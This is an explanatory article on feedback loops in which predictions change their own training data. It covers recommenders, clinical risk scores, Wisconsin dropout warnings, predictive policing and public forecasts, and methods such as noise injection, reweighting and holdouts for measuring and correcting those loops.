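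These figures are a lower bound on Google's performative power, because the researchers kept the changes small enough for users not to notice. The researchers recruited the volunteers personally, so the sample wasn't representative, although the Commission had reported a similar loss in the UK for a two-place drop in its case. For the study of retraining, the main limitation is that the experiment measured only one step of the loop. Google's models didn't retrain on the rearranged results alone, so nobody could observe whether the effect would have grown.

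### Detecting feedback with added noise

A platform can measure how much its predictions affect later ones by adding a small random amount to each prediction before using it. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposed this method for large systems in which many models feed into each other and engineers can't list every route that feedback might take. Because the added noise is random, it is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. If later predictions rise and fall with the noise, the system must have feedback, and the slope of that relationship measures how strong it is. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) relates the method to instrumental variables, which economists use to separate cause from correlation.

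Wager and colleagues regress the next prediction on the noise. To estimate b for a retrained recommender, the platform can regress the recorded outcome on it instead. The standard error of the estimate is roughly

natural variation in the outcome / (size of the noise × √number of showings)

If watch time has a standard deviation of 100 seconds and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 seconds, a million showings give an estimate with a standard error of 0.02. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 second, the platform would need 25 times as many showings for the same precision. More noise therefore lets the platform reach a given precision sooner, but makes recommendations worse in the meantime.

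This method works even at the fixed point, where the ordinary record contains no information about b. Unlike comparing successive models, it also doesn't require m to stay constant. But regressing each item's outcome only on its own noise can miss feedback between items. In the earlier example of two videos that a platform often recommends together, each video's own noise would give b = 0.5, although their shared error grows by a factor of 1.3 per round. To find the larger number, the platform would also have to regress each video's watch time on the other's noise. Noise that changes with every showing also averages out before it can shift anyone's tastes. To measure an effect on tastes, the platform would have to keep the same adjustment for the same viewer for months.

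In what they call a pilot study, Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 logged records from a classifier in a live search engine. They created the feedback themselves, using rules that raised some of the classifier's inputs after high predictions. The method recovered the shape of this feedback fairly well, even though the rules broke one of the method's assumptions. This shows that the method can work on realistic data, but the test did not measure feedback in the live system.

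### What the standard remedies do

Platforms have three standard remedies, and none of them deals with all the sources of feedback.

| Remedy | Effect on the data | Effect on b |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | Unseen items start to produce data | Slightly reduces the placement part |
| Reweighting by exposure | Rare placements count for more | Removes the placement part if the weights are right |
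| Holdout traffic | Some visitors' data are free of the predictions' influence | None, unless the model trains on those visitors |

With random exploration, the platform ignores its predictions in a small share of showings. If that share is 5%, the placement part of b falls by only 5%, for example from 0.8 to 0.76. The main benefit is that unlucky videos get another chance. The platform could also train only on the random showings, which would remove the placement part completely. But with a twentieth of the data, the predictions' random errors would be about 4.5 times as large.

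Exploration can also speed up changes in taste. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to their perfectly informed recommender, the user's interests drifted faster, because the recommender came across items more reinforcing than its first choices. More noise slowed the drift. They found that adding new items also slowed it, but only if the recommender tried them. Even a steady supply of new items didn't stop the drift under the perfectly informed recommender, which always returned to its top-ranked items.

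Reweighting weights each record by the inverse of the probability of its placement. Suppose a search result gets clicks from 43% of users in first place and 24% in second. Its average is 41% if it is in first place 90% of the time, and 26% if it is there 10% of the time. A model trained on these averages would learn the old ranking along with the result's quality. After reweighting, the average is 33.5% in both cases, the same as if the result had spent equal time in each place. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting made users better off and their choices less alike.

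Reweighting can't correct for a placement that never happened, and it gives a rare placement such a large weight that a few clicks can dominate the estimate. It therefore works best with exploration, which gives every placement a known probability above zero. The platform also has to record those probabilities at the time of placement. Neither remedy reverses a change in taste, because that is a real change in m rather than an error in the data.

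Holdout traffic is a random group of visitors whose recommendations don't depend on the model's predictions. If a video has a predicted watch time of 60 seconds, and people watch for 60 seconds in the main group but 30 in the holdout, then m is 30 and b is 30/60 = 0.5. If the same people stay in the holdout for a year, the comparison also includes changes in taste, but still misses effects that reach both groups, such as creators making more of whatever the main recommender promotes. Wager and colleagues added noise partly because it may be unclear what a complex system should do with its predictor switched off.

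### Do these loops narrow what people see?

The evidence from real platforms is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, which found that both the recommended films and the ones people chose became less varied over time. Barlacchi and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to. But Jiang and colleagues also cite three studies of online news that found evidence against such narrowing, and a 2015 study of Facebook in which people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

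Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose ten listeners each play one artist, all different. A recommender then introduces all ten to the same three artists, and they stop playing anything else. Each person hears three artists instead of one, but the group hears three instead of ten. Barlacchi and colleagues cite studies of real platforms that found this pattern, with variety rising for individuals and falling across the group. A study of individuals and a study of total sales could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same platform.

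A decline in variety over time, as on MovieLens, could mean that the recommender is narrowing people's tastes or that people settle on favourites anyway. The zero-adoption simulations show that variety can decline even when a recommender has no influence. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't get the recommendations.

Short studies that find little narrowing have the opposite weakness, because they may end before most of the effect appears. In the earlier example with 90% carry-over, only about half of the effect on taste appears within the first seven rounds. Barlacchi and colleagues note that researchers usually have short observation periods and limited access to platforms' data. None of the live studies described here randomly varied a platform's predictions and then followed the effects through several retrainings, although companies may have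 run such tests without publishing them.

The evidence that recommenders concentrate total demand on popular items is therefore stronger than the evidence that they narrow what each person sees. But the amount of concentration depends on the recommender and the market. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, concentration was large on Amazon for several recommenders and slight on Last.fm for most of them.

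## Risk scores and public forecasts in use

Doctors who see a high predicted risk treat the patient to prevent the predicted outcome, whereas the operators of a video platform want people to watch for as long as the model predicts. Feedback from a medical risk score is therefore self-defeating, and the better the treatment works, the more misleading the patient records become as training data.

### How a prevented harm lowers the next score

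Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, consider a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose a hospital has many such patients and treats a share of them equal to the score, so that a score of 30% means treatment for 30 in 100. Then

outcome = 0.5 − 0.4 × prediction + noise

so m is the untreated risk and b is −0.4. The first model learns from records made before anyone used a score, and correctly predicts 50%. Of 100 patients, the hospital treats 50, and 5 of those have clots. So do 25 of the 50 it doesn't treat. Treatment has prevented 20 clots, but the record shows only 20 more patients with a high score and no clot, who look like false alarms. A model retrained on these results predicts 30%.

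The left half of the table continues the calculation. The right half uses a steeper rule, under which the hospital treats nobody with a score of 20% or less, everybody with a score of 50% or more, and a proportionate share of those in between.

| Model | Score | Treated | Clots | Score (steep rule) | Treated | Clots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| First retraining | 30% | 30% | 38% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
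| Second retraining | 38% | 38% | 34.8% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Third retraining | 34.8% | 34.8% | 36.1% | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Under the gentle rule, the score settles at 0.5/1.4, or 35.7%, and is then accurate. But more patients have clots than under the first model, because fewer get treatment. Under the steep rule, the score never settles. The feedback coefficient is minus the treatment effect times the rise in the share treated per point of score. With a 40-point effect, retraining on the newest batch makes the score cycle if the share treated rises by more than 2.5 points per point of score.

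In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove that if a higher score always brings more treatment, there is exactly one fixed point. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless they start exactly at the fixed point. They also show that a better fitting method can make measured performance worse, which might lead a hospital to reject an improved model.

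Keeping old data would stop the swings but not the underestimate, because averaging leads to the same fixed point. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) assumes that people read a score as the risk under ordinary care if nobody used the score. That risk is m, but the fixed point is m/(1 − b). Retraining can also make a model underestimate the effect of a particular cause. In one of Liley and colleagues' examples, a score reveals that a drug is dangerous, so doctors take patients off it. A new model that links the original prescriptions to the later outcomes would then underestimate the drug's danger.

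### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system used more than 40 facts about each student, school and district to predict whether students in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated nearly a decade of the system's predictions.

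The department trained new models every year on the five latest cohorts whose results it knew. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 learned from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and at least three of those cohorts had received scores themselves. The delay makes such a loop less stable. A window of five batches normally tolerates any b above −5, but if the newest batch is five years old, the limit is about −1.2. (This is a calculation from the linear equation, not a published result.)

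To measure the effect of a warning, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just above and just below the system's cutoff. The system labelled students high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 percentage points, was below 78.5%. Students close to this cutoff were much alike apart from the label, so a sudden change in graduation rates there would show the label's effect.

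Among 1,888 students near the cutoff, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Moving from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Farina and Perdomo cite the study as evidence of a jump at the cutoff, but both intervals include zero.

Even if both estimates are right, the two labels together change the outcome by only about 7 points, while the score can vary by 100 points. That makes b about −0.07 on average, which is far too small to make the scores oscillate under retraining. A student whose chance of graduating is very close to the cutoff could still get alternating labels, as in the earlier school example, but the score would move by about 5 points instead of jumping between 0 and 1.

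The scores understated graduation rates, as they would if help for students had made the warnings false. But White students with an 80% graduation rate had scores of around 35%, and non-White students with the same rate had scores near 60%. An effect of 5 points can't explain gaps of 20 to 45 points.

The effect may be small because schools had little to offer the students they identified. Perdomo and colleagues found that selecting students using only school and district data would have produced a group with a 68% graduation rate, compared with 61% when individual data was also used. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting whole schools or districts would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Targeting them wouldn't remove the feedback, since a school that improved with extra help would also get a better score next time.

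### Hospital models after deployment

Some medical treatments change outcomes far more than a warning label does, so feedback can be stronger in hospitals. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this feedback in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using 130,000 critical-care admissions at two US institutions. According to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023), they examined retraining a model after use, building a new model while another was in use, and running two models at once.

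*AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) describes a simulation study in which models predicting kidney injury and death could damage their own accuracy and each other's. For example, if kidney warnings lead to treatment that also saves lives, a mortality model trained on the results will underestimate the danger of kidney injury. A hospital that tests each model separately would miss this effect. The simulation shows how such damage can arise, but not how often it has happened.

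Records from real hospitals are harder to interpret. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues cite an analysis in which a sepsis score increasingly overestimated risk during the COVID pandemic. Either successful treatment or a change in the kinds of patients arriving would produce that pattern.

Doctors' actions can also enter a model's inputs. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports a test of an early sepsis model from the software company Epic. The test measured how often the model ranked a random patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when the test excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from information that staff had generated by responding to the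 illness. If alerts prompt extra blood tests and the next model uses those tests as inputs, its predictions will partly reflect the earlier model's alerts.

Retraining isn't harmful in itself. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed emergency-department records from 2018 to 2023. The same measure was 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.875 with the original model. But predictions can't change who was admitted in past records, so b is zero.

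Some medical scores are self-reinforcing. Fybish and Susnjak contrast readmission scores, which prompt follow-up care, with mortality scores, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Suppose 80% of a group of patients would die with full treatment and all would die without it. If doctors withdraw treatment whenever the score is above 75%, all the patients die and the next model predicts a 100% risk of death. The data then contain no evidence that 20% could have survived, and the model appears more accurate than before.

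### Job-seeker profiling

Many employment offices use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets job training. If the training works, the feedback is self-defeating, as in the hospital. Rodemann and colleagues illustrated their theory with German labour-market records. In one cohort, they simulated giving job training to the people with the highest predicted risk, varying the share trained from 1% to 50%. They assumed that everyone who got job training found work, so the simulation doesn't measure the real effect of profiling. If job training were that effective, a model retrained on only the newest results would give low scores to the people it had helped, and similar people would not get job training in the next round.

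In another cohort of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed entry in their records after 14 days. The theory guaranteed that a model retrained on the changed data would have an error at most 0.3 higher on the whole population than on its training data. The 3% of people whose records had changed accounted for 0.29 of that 0.3. A forecaster who always said 50% would have an error of 0.69, so changes to even a small share of records make the guarantee rather weak. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise an illustration, because applying the theory would require records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable.

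### Patrols and the crimes they find

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to suggest where to send patrols. Officers find crimes where they patrol, those crimes enter the data, and the next forecast sends more officers to the same place. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this loop using an urn model from probability theory, with red balls for recorded crimes in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day, a single officer goes to the district that matches a ball drawn at random. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

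If both districts have the same crime rate, each district's expected share of new records equals its share of patrols, so m = 0 and b = 1. The patrols don't tend towards an even split, and the final split depends on the starting records and chance. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the chance of finding a crime is 10% per visit in neighborhood A and 11% in neighborhood B, B eventually gets all the patrols with probability 1. A split in proportion to crime would give B about 52%. The fixed point with every patrol in B is E-stable because the slope there is 10/11, which is below 1, whereas the slope with every patrol in A is 11/10.

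The proof describes the long-run outcome, which can take extremely long to reach. By the power law for equal weighting, once A's share is small, halving it takes about 2,000 times as many records. If the districts start with 100 records each and we ignore chance, A still has a third of the patrols after about 300,000 recorded crimes. The slopes and these figures are calculations from the urn, not published results. A system that discards old records can reach the extreme much sooner.

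Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use. The two districts with the most records had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so a proportionate split would send 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. When the simulations used an urn model that lost 1% of its balls each day, they converged on sending every patrol to that district. The researchers then tested the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system, retraining it daily on the latest 180 days of data. Its patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the proportionate split.

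Residents also report crimes regardless of where the patrols are. If the crime rates are equal and reports get the same weight as officers' discoveries, b falls from 1 to 1/3 and the fixed point is an even split. With reports included, the researchers' formula gives the busier of the two Oakland districts 59.9% of patrols, only about 3 percentage points too many. This assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

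Their remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If a district gets 90% of the patrols, the system drops 90% of the crimes officers find there and 10% of those they find in the other district. This is a random version of reweighting by exposure. In the simulations, it brought patrols close to the right shares, though PredPol's forecasts stayed noisy.

How far this describes real policing is open to dispute. Ensign and colleagues write that real systems have been "empirically shown" to be susceptible, but the evidence they cite is a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac with an artificial population of drug users. If the software is trained only on crimes that residents report, patrols add nothing to the data and this loop disappears. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, the feedback is at least partly self-defeating, and a district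 could lose its patrols because they had reduced crime there.

Other simplifications favour the software. In the urn model, officers find crimes at the true rate, whereas real discoveries and reports may be skewed between districts. Ensign and colleagues expect the runaway loop to occur even without this assumption, but warn that their remedy may then not work. The proof is therefore strong evidence that software trained on officers' discoveries can go wrong even when the police record crime honestly, but it doesn't measure what happened in any city.

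### Forecasts that everybody sees

Researchers can compare people with different risk scores because each score concerns one person, but a traffic forecast or a public warning about influenza reaches everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. Rodemann and colleagues treat navigation apps as a classic source of self-defeating forecasts but don't measure how strongly drivers respond.

In an illustration by Liley and colleagues, a forecast of high influenza leads to widespread vaccination, which keeps cases low, and a naive reader of the low case count would conclude that people no longer need the vaccine. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) describes a similar loop in electricity grids, where an operator that forecasts high demand may raise prices, which then reduces demand. Neither work measures the size of the response.

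A forecaster, like a platform, could measure how its forecasts affect the outcome by adding random variation to them. On the road with m = 90 and b = −0.5, suppose the navigation service randomly announces 55 cars a minute on some days and 65 on others. Average traffic would differ by 5 cars a minute between the two groups of days. If traffic otherwise varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 10, a test lasting about four months would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The service would have to publish forecasts that it knows are slightly wrong.

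### Why logs are not enough

Xie and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a shop that restocks early whenever its model predicts a shortage. Sales stay flat, either because demand was stable or because the early order prevented a shortage. A model retrained on the sales figures alone would treat both cases as stable demand.

Recording the treatment orders helps, but the records may still not show what patients' risk would have been without treatment. Suppose every patient in one hospital ward has a 10% risk of a clot with or without treatment, while in another ward the risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If every patient in both wards gets a high score and treatment, both wards record the same scores, treatments and 10% clot rate. Nobody could tell the wards apart even from perfect records, because neither ward has an untreated patient.

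Doctors usually have a reason for not treating a patient with a high score, such as a reassuring sign that the model didn't use. These untreated patients are therefore not a fair substitute for treated ones, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against training an updated score on them.

Xie and colleagues propose that each record include the model version, the data available to it, the forecast, the rule that turned the forecast into an action, the action, any human override or constraint, and the outcome. As on platforms, reweighting would also require the probability of each action. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients the predictions have affected. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody in Wisconsin systematically recorded the help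 that schools gave in response to the scores. Researchers could estimate the effect of a label, but they could not tell which kinds of help worked.

Random variation supplies the missing comparison. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning yes/no predictions at random before training a model, then testing whether the two groups have different outcomes. If s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

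3.84 × s × (2 − s) / (2 × d²)

For rates of 50% and 10%, as in the second ward, the required sample size is about 10. It is about 525 for a rise in graduation from 78% to 82.8%, which is close to the Wisconsin estimate, and about 19,000 for rates of 50% and 51%. At these sizes, the test would miss a real effect about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many people. The test can also miss effects that cancel out, as when a prediction helps some people and harms others.

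The researchers' estimate for Wisconsin had a standard error of about 3.5 points, partly because they had to separate the label's effect from how graduation rates change steadily with the score. If the department had assigned labels at random to the same 1,888 students, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points, small enough to distinguish an effect of 4.8 points from zero.

A hospital that wants to update a risk score also needs to know what patients' risk would be without it. Liley and colleagues suggest a holdout group, like those platforms use, of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin reduces the risk but has small risks of its own, so doctors use a score to decide who should take it. Women in the holdout group would get the best care available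 without the score, and the next model would be trained only on their data.

Withholding the score can seriously harm patients. In the blood-clot example, estimating the 50% risk with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 625 patients. If the score would have led doctors to treat half of them, and that half instead gets no treatment, about 125 will have clots that treatment could have prevented. Doctors using their own judgement would prevent some of these clots.

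Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that avoiding a holdout is often worse than using one, because a biased score harms patients throughout the population. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm from using well-chosen holdouts grows like the number of patients to the power 2/3. If the number of patients grows a thousandfold, that harm grows a hundredfold, while the harm from a score that stays biased grows a thousandfold. The argument is therefore stronger for a score that covers millions of people than for one used in a small hospital or for a rare disease.

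Hospitals could also randomise treatment only for patients whose scores are close to the cutoff, where doctors have the least reason to prefer one choice. This would measure the treatment effect near the cutoff with much less risk of harm to patients. It would not show the untreated risk of patients with the highest scores, whom doctors would be least willing to leave untreated.
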